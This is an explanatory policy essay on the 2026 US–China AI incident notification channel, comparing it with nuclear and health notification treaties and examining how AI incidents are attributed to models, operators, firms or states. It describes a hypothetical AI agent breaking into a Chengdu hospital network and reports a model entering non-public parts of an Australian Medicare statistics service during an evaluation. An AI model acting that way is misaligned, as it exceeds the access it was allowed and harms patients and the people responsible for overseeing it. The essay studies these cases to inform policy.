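# Attributing AI incidents to states, firms or third parties under bilateral notification duties

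## The US–China incident channel and the models it covers

The US–China incident channel is a line of communication the two governments are to use to warn each other of serious events involving artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2026, during a state visit to Washington by the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, they agreed to set it up. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm. After an incident, a government may not know whose system was involved, which limits what it can tell the other.

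In a hypothetical case, an AI agent, meaning a model connected to software that lets it issue commands and carry out long tasks by itself, breaks into the network of a hospital group in Chengdu and locks staff out of their patient records. Surgeons postpone operations and ambulances go elsewhere. Investigators trace the commands to servers in a third country that someone rented under a false name. The agent's behavior is consistent with several strong models, some American and some Chinese. Neither Beijing nor Washington knows whose model it was, and Washington may not have heard of the break-in at all. The model could have been running on an American company's servers under a customer's account, or it could have been one that a Chinese company publishes for anyone to download, an altered copy of such a model, or files stolen from a laboratory. Settling the question requires an attribution,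 which is a finding about who or what caused an incident and may concern the model, the people running it or the state responsible.

### What the two governments agreed

The channel began as an American proposal. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on it in his meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. China's Commerce Ministry said that week that the latest round of trade consultations had included the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). The subject therefore came up through economic officials rather than through the military or the agencies that handle cyberattacks.

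The summit produced no signed text on AI, at least in public. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, noted as the visit ended that the presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement. The White House then released a fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government issued a statement the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduced the key sentences of both.

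| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |

The difference between "SI" and "AI" could matter a lot or not at all, depending on what "SI" means. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly everything. If the American wording has that meaning, it would cover few or no incidents today, and the agent in the Chengdu hospital would hardly count. But President Donald Trump uses "super intelligence" simply as a new name for AI, and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to adopt it (CBS News, *Trump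 and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The Chinese statement keeps the old name. China's state news agency Xinhua also wrote "artificial intelligence" in November when it reported a speech in which Bessent had spoken of superintelligence (Shi and Liu, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, 2026). Both governments most likely mean the same technology.

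It is not entirely clear how much of that technology they mean. *NO ILLUSIONS*, The Yeshiva World's account of the same November speech, describes the alerts as covering incidents that involve the most powerful systems. If that is the intended scope, a less powerful, freely available model that shuts down a hospital would fall outside the channel, however serious the harm to patients.

Neither statement sets a threshold of harm or danger at which a warning becomes due. Berkowitz pointed out at the time that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found nothing in the public materials on who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. In the Chengdu case, all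 of these gaps would cause problems within hours. An incident involving one hospital group may or may not be serious enough to report. The person who answers in Washington might be a Treasury official with no authority to question an AI company. Any American official who takes the call would also have no agreed next step, such as acknowledging the alert, searching company records or handing over evidence.

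Plans for a separate military line also make staffing awkward. The two sides agreed at the summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). An AI agent that breaks into a network can look like a military cyberattack, particularly in the first hours. Officials would have to choose a line before they knew what kind of event they were facing, and a message on the military line would suggest something different from one on a line for accidents.

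The September statements commit the two governments to building a communication channel, but the wording that ChinaTechNews.com reproduced does not commit either government to using it. That wording therefore does not establish a duty to notify, which is an undertaking by one government to tell another about a defined kind of event.

### Bessent's account: warnings about a government's own models

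Bessent described the channel more fully on 10 November 2026, in a speech in New York to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit. He said the wider dialogue on superintelligence was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On the more important question of whose incidents the channel is for, Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which drew on the text the Treasury released, summarised him as expecting a direct channel so that either nation could promptly alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models".

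The words "involving its models" are Newsroom America's paraphrase, not a quotation from Bessent. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), also reporting the released remarks, included the same condition, describing alerts about incidents involving "each country's superintelligence models". ChinaTechNews.com's report mentioned a direct channel for serious incidents without saying whose models it covered. Because two outlets took the condition from the Treasury's text, Bessent probably expressed it in some form. Whether he meant it as a limit is harder to judge. He was speaking at a gala dinner and may have referred to a country's models without having stolen copies in mind, and neither government's September statement contains the condition.

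If the channel covers only each country's own models, a government has to know before sending a warning that a serious incident has happened, that an AI model played a part in it and that the model was its own. In the Chengdu case no single government knows all of this. Beijing can see the damage but cannot tell whether the model was Chinese. If the model was American, its developer may hold records that would show it, but the company has no reason to search them until it learns of the incident at the hospital in Chengdu. Washington therefore knows of no incident to report. Beijing could ask Washington about the model, but that would be an enquiry rather than a warning, and Washington might well hear it as an accusation.

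ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026) described the original American proposal as a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. That description defines an incident by its possible effects, regardless of who owns the model. The Chengdu break-in might therefore qualify on the first day, whereas under the November description it might not qualify until an investigation had finished, and some investigations never reach a firm answer.

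### The state of the talks in December 2026

The public announcements after September added little about the channel. On 3 October, a week after the two governments announced it, Axios published an interview in which Bessent presented the notification system as something the United States was going to propose (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* (2026) reported that he was assuming Beijing would agree. Axios may have recorded the interview before the summit. If not, the September announcement had settled less than its confident wording suggests. EconoTimes noted that in his November speech Bessent still gave no date for the channel to open and no procedure for handling alerts.

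Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where Asia-Pacific leaders were gathering. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into how to define it. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That rule covers how armed forces use AI and has no direct bearing on who warns whom when a model does damage.

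It is unclear whether the separate exchange promised for November took place. EconoTimes noted that two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had still not announced a date for the exchange, and by early December no public account of it or its results had appeared. The governments may have treated the Shenzhen talks as the exchange, officials may have met quietly, or the exchange may have been delayed. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. As far as the public record shows, the channel was still a plan in early December, with no known opening date, point of contact or threshold.

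### How a model can be run, and by whom

The phrase "its models" becomes ambiguous once a model crosses a border, which models can easily do. A country might call a model its own because one of its companies trained it, because the computers running it are on its territory, or because its citizens or officials are running it. When an American company runs its own model on machines in Virginia for an American customer, all three criteria point to the United States. Once the model is moved abroad, they can point to three different countries.

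The AI models at issue are large neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function performs well. The finished weights are stored in a computer file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model, with or without the consent of the developer, the firm or body that trained it. The operator is the person, group or state running the model when the incident happens. The operator may be the developer or an unrelated party on another continent.

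Supervision is closest when a model's weights stay on servers the developer controls. Customers send requests over the internet through an account, and the developer can record this traffic, link it to the account and cut the customer off. Someone who steals a customer's password can also misuse the model, but their requests still leave traces in the developer's systems. Attribution is easiest when the developer is also the operator. EconoTimes, citing OpenAI, reported that in June 2026 one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian statistics service for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI was running the model itself, so it could identify the model as its own.

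Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on private or rented machines. The developer then sees none of the requests and cannot stop the model. If the Chengdu agent was running on an open-weight model from a Chinese company, that company might recognise its product but would have no record of the attack. Chinese developers publish many of the leading open-weight models, and their government seems to have become more worried about this. The News International reported that Bessent attributed his proposal for an alert system partly to what he called China's sudden epiphany about the risks of its own open-source AI. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that China's commerce and science ministries have proposed export controls on 23 more AI-related technologies, citing the danger that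 AI could escape control or spread improperly.

Anyone who has a model's weights can change them. One method is fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new data. It costs far less than training a model from scratch, and an operator can use it to teach the model a specialised skill or to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Another method is merging, which combines the weights of two or more models into one. The resulting model, called a derivative, can circulate under a new name and behave quite differently from the original. Its model origin, meaning the developer and base model from which it descends, stays the same. If a hobbyist in Europe fine-tunes a Chinese base model and a criminal group in a third country runs it, the model still has a Chinese origin, but it would be odd to hold that Beijing should have known what the group was doing with it.

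A stolen copy is a set of model weights that someone has taken from a developer without permission and runs elsewhere. Much as with an open-weight model, the thief needs no account, and the developer has no records of the copy's use and cannot shut it down. But nobody else expects the model to be outside the company. A developer that has not noticed the theft may tell its government in good faith that its model cannot have been in Chengdu, because the model runs only on the company's own servers. If the developer has noticed, warning Beijing would amount to admitting that an American laboratory had lost control of its most valuable files.

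A company can distil another developer's model without access to its weights. It collects a large number of the model's answers and trains its own model on them, and the new model picks up some of the original's abilities and often some of its habits. The United States has accused Chinese developers of doing this to American models on an industrial scale, as The Yeshiva World mentioned in its report on Bessent's speech. A distilled model has its own weights and its own developer, so investigators in Chengdu who recognised an American model's turns of phrase in the agent's messages might be looking at a model that a Chinese company had trained.

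### The precedent of 1971

Governments have created a duty like this before, for nuclear weapons, which were much easier to track. On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, usually called the Accidents Measures Agreement. Each promised, among other things, to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The two governments had already had a direct line for eight years, popularly remembered as the "red telephone", and commentators have compared the AI channel to it. The 1971 agreement added a binding duty to notify and a description of the incidents that trigger it.

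## What triggers a duty to notify

A trigger is the condition that must hold before a duty to notify applies. It specifies the kind of event, how dangerous the event has to be, and what connects it to a particular government. Treaties differ a good deal on that connection. Under an ownership trigger, a government must report incidents involving its own system, which is how Bessent seems to have described the AI channel. Under a territorial trigger, it must report incidents on its territory or in activities under its jurisdiction (legal authority). Under a knowledge trigger, it must report every incident of the agreed kind that it learns of, regardless of where the incident happened or who owned the system.

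An ownership trigger requires a government to know whose system was involved. A territorial trigger usually requires it to know only where the incident happened, and a knowledge trigger only that it happened. The central duty in the 1971 agreement is closer to a knowledge trigger, though the agreement is easy to remember as a promise by each superpower to report its own accidents.

### The text of the 1971 agreement

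The agreement came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their nuclear missiles. The US Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) gives the text with a short history. The two delegations feared that a malfunction, a human error or an unauthorised act could start a war, so they set up one working group on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and another on improving the direct line between the capitals. The Stanley Center (2020), an American policy institute, traces the direct line to a US working paper of December 1962, which already warned that one side could mistake the other's accident for a deliberate act. A message can help prevent that mistake even if the sender does not yet know what went wrong.

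The first sentence of Article 2 requires notification when "a nuclear weapon" might detonate because of an accident, an unauthorised act or "any other unexplained incident". It does not require the weapon to belong to the government that reports it. The drafters did write such conditions in other articles. Article 1, on safeguards, covers the weapons under each party's own control, and Article 4 requires advance notice of planned missile launches that will leave a party's own territory in the direction of the other.

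The second sentence of Article 2 does assign a duty by ownership, requiring "the Party whose nuclear weapon is involved" to make every effort to render the weapon harmless or destroy it before it causes damage. Only the owner is likely to have the technicians, design knowledge and access to do this. Reporting an incident requires none of these, so it makes sense that the duty to report is wider than the duty to disarm the weapon.

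Article 2 can also be read more narrowly. The duty to disarm applies in the event of "such an incident", which seems to imply that one of the two parties owns the weapon. On that reading, Article 2 would not cover an incident with a British or Chinese bomb. The negotiating record gives some support to the wider reading. In April 1970 the Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, asked for measures to reduce the risk of war through "provocative attack by a third party", according to a telegram quoted in a note to Smith's *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation* (1970). But Semenov was stating an early position, and the agreement does not include his phrase. Even on the narrower reading, a government that learns of a possible detonation cannot delay notification until it knows which of the two countries owned the weapon.

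Article 3 covers events whose source is by definition unknown. Each government must notify the other immediately if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it finds signs of interference with those systems or their communications, provided that the event could create a risk of nuclear war between the two countries. The object may belong to neither country. In 1995 Russia's warning system detected a Norwegian research rocket, and President Boris Yeltsin put the country's strategic forces on high alert. On its face, Article 3 required Russia to notify the United States. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch beforehand, but according to Gottemoeller and Zhukov's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023), the notice never reached the defence ministry.

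Even a broadly drafted duty to notify depends on the news reaching someone who can act on it. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet warning system mistakenly reported five missile launches from the United States. Gottemoeller and Zhukov attribute the decision not to escalate the alert to a single colonel, Stanislav Petrov. He was right, and his caution may have prevented a catastrophe. But when a duty officer does not escalate an alarm, the government's leaders have nothing to report to the other side.

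Article 5 is weaker for other unexplained nuclear incidents. Each party must act in a way that makes the other less likely to misinterpret its actions. Notification is optional: a party "may inform the other Party or request information" when it thinks that the interest in averting nuclear war warrants this. The United States did something similar on 11 September 2001, when it raised the alert level of its forces after the terrorist attacks. Its message to Moscow, which Gottemoeller and Zhukov quote, explained that the alert was "not directed at Russia" and was due to the emergency. The attacks were not a nuclear incident, so the 1971 agreement did not strictly apply. The message did not name an attacker, and did not need to, because its purpose was to explain American behavior.

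Under Articles 2 and 3, notification can come before attribution. These duties are limited by the kind of danger an incident poses. Article 2 applies only if there is a possible nuclear detonation and a risk of nuclear war. If thieves took a warhead and nobody thought they could set it off, the theft would probably fall under Article 5, which makes reporting optional. An ordinary reactor accident would fall outside Article 2 however many people it harmed. The agreement does not specify who decides whether a risk of war exists. In practice, the government with the information decides first, and it may conclude that the other government does not need to know.

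### The messages prepared in 1976

Five years after signing the agreement, the two governments settled on six short messages to send, each consisting of the code word ATOM and a number. Both governments kept the full text for each number in their capitals. The protocol setting out these messages is dated 30 September 1976 and took effect the following March. The US Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977) reproduces the protocol. The protocol is the best evidence of how the governments understood their duties.

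| Short message | Situation | What the full text adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorised or other unexplained incident with a possible nuclear detonation | Details will follow |
| ATOM 222 | Warning systems have detected unidentified objects | The sender asks for urgent clarification and promises more information |
| ATOM 333 | The sender has detected interference with warning systems or their communications | The sender asks for urgent clarification and promises more information |
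| ATOM 444 | A failed launch has sent a missile without a nuclear weapon beyond the sender's territory, or may do so | The sender wants to prevent a misinterpretation; details will follow |
| ATOM 555 | An unexplained nuclear incident in which the sender might misread the receiver's actions | The sender asks for urgent clarification and promises more information |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident in which the receiver might misread the sender's actions | Details will follow |

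ATOM 444 is the only message that requires the sender to identify the system as its own. ATOM 111, the message for Article 2, reports that an incident "has occurred" without naming an owner. A government could send it about its own warhead, the other side's, or one whose owner it didn't know. The protocol did narrow Article 2 in one respect, by describing the relevant danger as nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union rather than nuclear war in general.

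The protocol also added a duty to answer. Article 5 had only permitted governments to request information. Under the protocol, a government that receives ATOM 222, 333 or 555, which ask for help in understanding an event, must urgently send whatever appropriate information it has about the situation. The other messages simply report an event, and a government that receives one replies with as much information as it considers necessary.

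The code numbers were meant to save minutes. According to the Department of Defense, a message of two or three sentences could go to Moscow within five minutes of the president's approval, and translating an official Soviet message had typically taken about ten. A code number with an agreed meaning in both languages needs no drafting or translation. It also spares officials from deciding during an emergency how much to admit. The sender of ATOM 111 admits little more than that something dangerous has happened.

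### Reactor accidents and disease outbreaks

The main treaty on civilian nuclear accidents is the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body. Governments drafted it after the explosion at the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl, which Swedish monitoring stations noticed before Moscow announced it. Article 1 covers accidents in a state's own facilities and activities and in those of "persons or legal entities under its jurisdiction or control". The state must notify the IAEA and another state "forthwith" if the accident has caused, or could cause, a cross-border release of radioactive material that could matter for safety in that other state.

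The convention combines an ownership trigger with a territorial one, and it covers the activities of private companies. The duty to notify falls on the government with authority over the activity. If a privately owned power station leaks, the government that regulates it must send the warning, whether or not it is legally responsible for what the company did. The station need not be on that government's territory, because the convention covers reactors "wherever located", including on a ship at sea.

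Some negotiators wanted a broader duty to notify. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), which contains the record of the talks, includes a joint proposal from France, India, Japan and other countries. The proposal would have covered any accident on a state's territory as well as any accident in an activity under its jurisdiction. A country would have had to report a foreign warhead that came down on its soil and contaminated its neighbours. France said at the end of the talks that it would have preferred a treaty covering all nuclear accidents "irrespective of their origin".

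Nuclear weapons were the obstacle, because until the day before the final session the American expert had instructions to oppose any reference to them, even an implicit one. The compromise was Article 3, under which states "may notify" others of accidents that Article 1 does not cover. The American, Soviet, Chinese and British experts then each indicated that their governments would report weapons accidents voluntarily. Sweden's expert accepted the result with the greatest reluctance, pointing out that the public would ask why there was no clear obligation. The United States and China have therefore already taken part in one negotiation where a proposed duty became optional because of military secrecy. The same could easily happen with AI, since their armed forces and intelligence agencies use some of the same models as everyone else.

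Italy's expert made a more basic objection, that a government had to report an accident only if it judged that the release would cross a border and matter for safety on the other side. He wanted the country with the damaged reactor to have a duty to notify until it was clear that the accident would not affect other states. Italy refused to join the consensus on the treaty's scope without this change. The final text does cover accidents that "may" have effects abroad, but the government of the country where the accident happened, which has the most to hide, still makes the first judgment about those effects.

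The convention allows for doubt about causes. Under Article 5, a notifying state must provide the data available at the time, including the "assumed or established cause", so it cannot use an unfinished investigation to justify delaying its warning. But it must also identify the facility or activity involved, and the duty to notify falls on whichever state has authority over that facility or activity. When no state admits to an accident, as happened after monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium in 2017, a country that measures the contamination may warn others but has no duty under Article 2 to do so.

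Public health law comes closer to covering incidents whose source is unknown. The International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization (WHO) describes as legally binding on 196 countries, require governments to report certain health emergencies. The WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) defines disease to include illness "irrespective of origin or source", and Article 7 uses the same words for events. Under that article, a government with evidence of an unexpected or unusual event within its territory that may amount to an international emergency must give the WHO all relevant public health information. It cannot wait to find out whether a pathogen came from an animal, a laboratory or an attacker.

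The words "within its territory" in Article 7 are just as important as the often-quoted phrase about origin. They make the trigger territorial, so a government does not have to report an outbreak abroad merely because its spies or scientists have heard of one. Article 9 does require states to report, as far as practicable, some risks they identify outside their territory, when infected people, disease carriers or contaminated goods have crossed a border. Reports under the Regulations also go to the WHO, whose staff can compare what several countries have seen. On a direct line between Washington and Beijing, each government would have to interpret the other's message by itself.

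### Why "unexplained" was easier to apply to nuclear weapons

The word "unexplained" worked reasonably well in 1971 because much about a nuclear incident would have been clear from the start. Only five countries had openly tested nuclear weapons, and two of them were parties to the agreement. If American officials knew that a weapon was not theirs, they had few other possible owners to consider.

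Governments also kept the weapons in their own custody, under guard and on inventories. A president who needed to know whether a warhead was missing could order a count. The assumption that states held all the weapons weakened later, although a warhead still could not be copied like a file. In 1984 a US Senate resolution, which Gottemoeller and Zhukov quote, listed "possession of nuclear arms by a terrorist group" among the ways a nuclear confrontation could start.

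A nuclear explosion is hard to confuse with anything else because it produces a flash, a shock wave and radioactive debris, which instruments can detect from far away. Missile warnings were less reliable, as the false alarm of 1983 showed, but even then the officers on duty knew what kind of event they were supposed to be looking at. When an incident was unexplained, the unknown was usually its cause or the intention behind it.

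Investigators may not know for some time that AI played any part in an incident. A hospital network can fail because of an AI agent, criminals using ordinary tools or a faulty software update, and the first symptoms may be identical. If AI did play a part, the number of possible operators is enormous. Private companies rather than governments hold most of the relevant systems, and a government cannot order a count of the copies of an open-weight model.

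Replacing "nuclear weapon" with "AI system" in Article 2 of the 1971 agreement would not produce an equally clear duty. The article covers a "possible" detonation, which adds few cases because so few events look like a nuclear explosion. Possible AI involvement would cover far more cases, since an AI agent could have carried out a large share of the intrusions that companies and hospitals suffer. If governments read "possible" broadly, they would flood the notification channel with reports of routine computer crime. If they required proof that AI was involved, warnings would often come too late. A workable trigger would have to depend much more on the severity of the harm, such as the number of patients at risk or signs that the same attack was spreading to other networks.

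### The triggers in the Chengdu case

In the Chengdu case, an ownership trigger would produce no warning until someone had identified the model. If investigators found that it was a Chinese company's open-weight model, Beijing would have the odd duty of warning Washington about damage that a Chinese model had done to a Chinese hospital. The warning might still be useful, since the same operator could attack American hospitals next, but by then the operator would have had weeks to do it.

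With a territorial trigger, the result depends on what has to be on the territory. If it is the harm, as in Article 7 of the Health Regulations, Beijing, as the victim's government, must report as soon as it has evidence of a qualifying incident, even if it knows nothing about the model's origin. If the trigger is control over the activity, as in the 1986 convention, the result is much less clear. The servers are in a third country, which is not a party to the channel, and the unidentified person who rented them could be a citizen of any country. An American developer would be under American jurisdiction, but it might not have been running the model, and it is debatable whether publishing or losing the weights makes a later break-in part of its activities. Under this trigger, it is possible that neither government has a duty to report.

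A knowledge trigger would require Beijing to report the break-in once it had good reason to think an AI agent was responsible. It would also require Washington to report if an American security company noticed the same agent at work, or if an intelligence agency saw the attack while monitoring Chinese networks. A prompt and detailed warning based on that monitoring could reveal to Beijing that the Americans were inside those networks. The 1971 agreement contains no exception for what a government learns by spying, but its duties cover only events that could lead to nuclear war, when protecting a source might seem a small matter. Officials in Washington might well protect the source rather than warn Beijing about an attack on a hospital in Chengdu.

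If the AI channel copied the limits of the 1971 agreement as well as its broad trigger, the Chengdu case would probably not require a report. Patients are in danger, but a break-in at one hospital group is unlikely to bring the two countries near war. That could change if Beijing suspected an American government operation, and the most suitable message would then resemble ATOM 555. Beijing would report an unexplained incident, say that it did not want to misread American actions, and ask for clarification. Under a rule like the one in the 1976 protocol, Washington would have to answer urgently with the appropriate information at its disposal. In 1976 that meant information the armed forces and intelligence agencies already held. In the Chengdu case, the most useful evidence might be in a private company's account records, which the American government would first have to obtain.

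## What it means to attribute an AI incident

Suppose the investigators in Chengdu eventually find that the agent used a Chinese company's open-weight model, that a criminal gang in a third country operated it, that a small software firm sold the gang the finished agent, and that no government was involved. Each of these findings is an attribution. A reporter who knew only about the model might write that Chinese AI had attacked a hospital, which would be true but would tell readers almost nothing about who was to blame.

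Attributing an AI incident can mean identifying the model, its operator, the firm that is answerable for it, or the state that is legally responsible. The incident channel, as Bessent seems to have described it, depends on identifying the model, while the police need to identify the operator. If the hospital group wants compensation, it needs a firm with money and a legal duty to pay, which might be the developer, the company that built a product on the model or the company that rented out the servers. A government considering sanctions or retaliation needs to know whether another state was behind the attack.

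### From the machine to the responsible party

Specialists in cyberattacks were drawing similar distinctions long before AI agents could break into computers. Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, separates attribution to a machine, to the person at the keyboard and to the party ultimately responsible. He imagines an attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas, which a man called George has taken over from Greece. George is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian criminal gang. Two weeks earlier, the gang's boss had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service, who complained about the San Francisco facility, but they did not discuss hacking.

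An investigator could know all of this and still not know which state to blame. Lin thinks that one could make a plausible case against Greece, China or Russia, and that without an agreed rule the choice is a matter of policy and politics. Real investigators probably wouldn't learn this much. The Arkansas computer's IP address would lead them to an internet provider, which may keep the relevant logs only briefly or have many customers sharing one address. To examine a machine abroad, they would normally need help from the authorities there. In the Chengdu case they would need that help from the first day, because the servers are in a third country.

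An AI model does not fit neatly into Lin's scheme. It is not a person, and it is not a machine in his sense because the same weights can run on thousands of machines at once. The nearest equivalent in older investigations is malicious software that several groups share. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) points out that some code is so common in intrusions that it does little to identify the intruder, while rarer code can be very useful. Researchers were reasonably certain that the programmers behind Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had also written another malicious program, Duqu, because the two shared key modules that were not widely available. A popular open-weight model resembles the common code, since anyone could have downloaded it. A model that only one company hosts would narrow the suspects to that company, its customers, people using their accounts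 and anyone who had stolen the weights.

The firm liable for an incident may not be the one that made the model. Developers often publish open-weight models under standard software licences that disclaim liability. Such a licence might protect the developer against a company that downloaded the model, but the Chengdu hospital group never agreed to it. Whether the group could sue would depend on the law of the country hearing the case, and on whether the developer, the agent's seller or the server company had been careless. A court could find one of these firms liable without deciding that any state had done wrong.

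Another difference from cyberattacks is that an AI incident may have no culprit. Lin notes that attribution traditionally becomes a concern only once investigators suspect foul play, and that they often presume malice when a system's behavior is very likely to be deliberate. If a program searched for passwords, copied files and deleted logs, it used to be safe to assume that somebody wanted it to. An AI agent may do all of this while pursuing a harmless task, as when a developer's own test reaches someone else's network. Nobody intended the harm in that case, but investigators looking for an attacker may mistake the operator for one.

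### What technical evidence can show

Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three layers. Technical analysts study how the intruders got in and what their code did. Operational analysts combine this with other intelligence and develop competing explanations of the attack. Senior officials then judge who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow with each layer, because analysts can learn from a log file how an intruder entered a network but can rarely learn the motive from it.

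Much of the evidence in their examples comes from human habits. When the United States indicted five Chinese military officers in 2014, prosecutors described hacking infrastructure that went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, in line with business hours in Shanghai. The Russian security company Kaspersky suspected that native Spanish speakers had written a spying program called Careto, partly because the code contained Spanish slang. A leader of the hacking collective Anonymous once forgot to turn on the software that concealed his internet address.

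AI agents probably make clues such as working hours and language less reliable. An agent can work without breaks, write fluent Spanish for an operator who speaks none and follow the same concealment routine every time. Rid and Buchanan already warned that working hours and language were easy to fake in a false flag operation, in which an attacker plants evidence to blame someone else. With an AI agent, misleading evidence could appear without anyone planting it. If a Brazilian gang used a Chinese model that sometimes wrote its notes in Chinese, investigators might wrongly infer that the gang's members spoke Chinese.

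Other evidence should hold up better. An operator who rents servers may leave registration details and activity logs with the company that owns them. Investigators usually need sources beyond the computers themselves to get further. In 1998 American officials discovered a long series of intrusions, later known as Moonlight Maze, into the Defense Department, NASA and several universities. The investigation initially overwhelmed the FBI. The Defense Department began to help in early 1999, and its analysts combined the digital evidence with intercepted communications, human sources and past overhead images of suspect buildings. They eventually attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

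Rid and Buchanan conclude from cases like this that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. This is probably only partly true of AI incidents. Governments still have intelligence sources that help identify an operator or a foreign sponsor, but if the model was hosted, its developer may initially know more than any intelligence agency.

Governments also decide how much effort to put into attribution. Rid and Buchanan argue that "attribution is what states make of it", and they expect a government to invest more when the damage is greater. Governments might not seriously investigate an agent that entered a foreign network and left without breaking anything, even if it was likely to do real damage next time. Time and the attacker's skill also limit what investigators can establish, and in a crisis leaders may have to act before the investigators are ready.

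Investigators who run out of evidence may fall back on prejudice. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who discover that a few local Shia activists carried out the 2012 cyberattack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. The investigators might assume that Iran had given the orders, even if the evidence did not fully support it. Chinese investigators who identified an American model in the Chengdu hospital could just as easily assume that an American agency had sent it.

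### When a state is responsible in law

The standard legal text is the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually called the Articles on State Responsibility. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted it. It is not a treaty, but international courts treat much of it as binding custom. A state is responsible only if the conduct counts as its own and also breaches one of its international obligations. Lawyers use "attribution" only for the first condition, so they can attribute an AI incident to a state that breached no obligation.

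Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs is the conduct of the state. Organs include ministries, armed forces, intelligence agencies and local authorities. If a Chinese army unit or the US National Security Agency operates an AI agent, the operation is attributed to China or the United States respectively. Under Article 7, this holds even when an organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, as long as it acts in an official capacity.

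The law is stricter here than ordinary diplomacy. Lin imagines a navy ship from the fictional country of Elbonia firing a missile at an American ship. He suggests that Elbonia might escape blame by showing that the captain had gone rogue, for instance by prosecuting him and sharing the ship's message traffic. That might well calm the US government, but a captain who fires his ship's missiles is normally acting as a naval officer, so under Article 7 the act would still be Elbonia's. The same would probably apply if a government's military AI agent did something nobody had ordered. The agent's unexpected behavior might affect whether the government had breached an obligation, but the operation would still be attributed to the government.

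Article 5 covers people and companies that are not state organs but have legal authority to exercise governmental power. The Commission's commentary gives the example of private security firms hired by a state as prison guards. A company that had legal authority to run part of a country's cyber defences could fall under the same rule while doing that work. An ordinary contract to supply the government with software would not be enough.

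Under Article 8, private conduct counts as the state's if the person was acting "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" the state. In the leading case on control, Nicaragua sued the United States over the contras, rebels who were fighting the Nicaraguan government in the 1980s. The International Court of Justice found in 1986 that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the rebels and had helped to plan some of their operations. But the court did not attribute the contras' abuses to the United States, which would have required proof of "effective control" over the particular operations in which the abuses took place. The United States was still responsible for its own acts, which included arming the rebels and mining Nicaraguan ports.

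This test is demanding. In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test for organised armed groups, which required only "overall control" of the group, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice declined to use it for state responsibility. If the same reasoning applies to AI, a government could give a gang a powerful model, the computers to run it and some advice on targets without becoming legally responsible for the gang's attack on a hospital. The government might well be responsible for helping the gang, but that is a different wrong and requires different proof.

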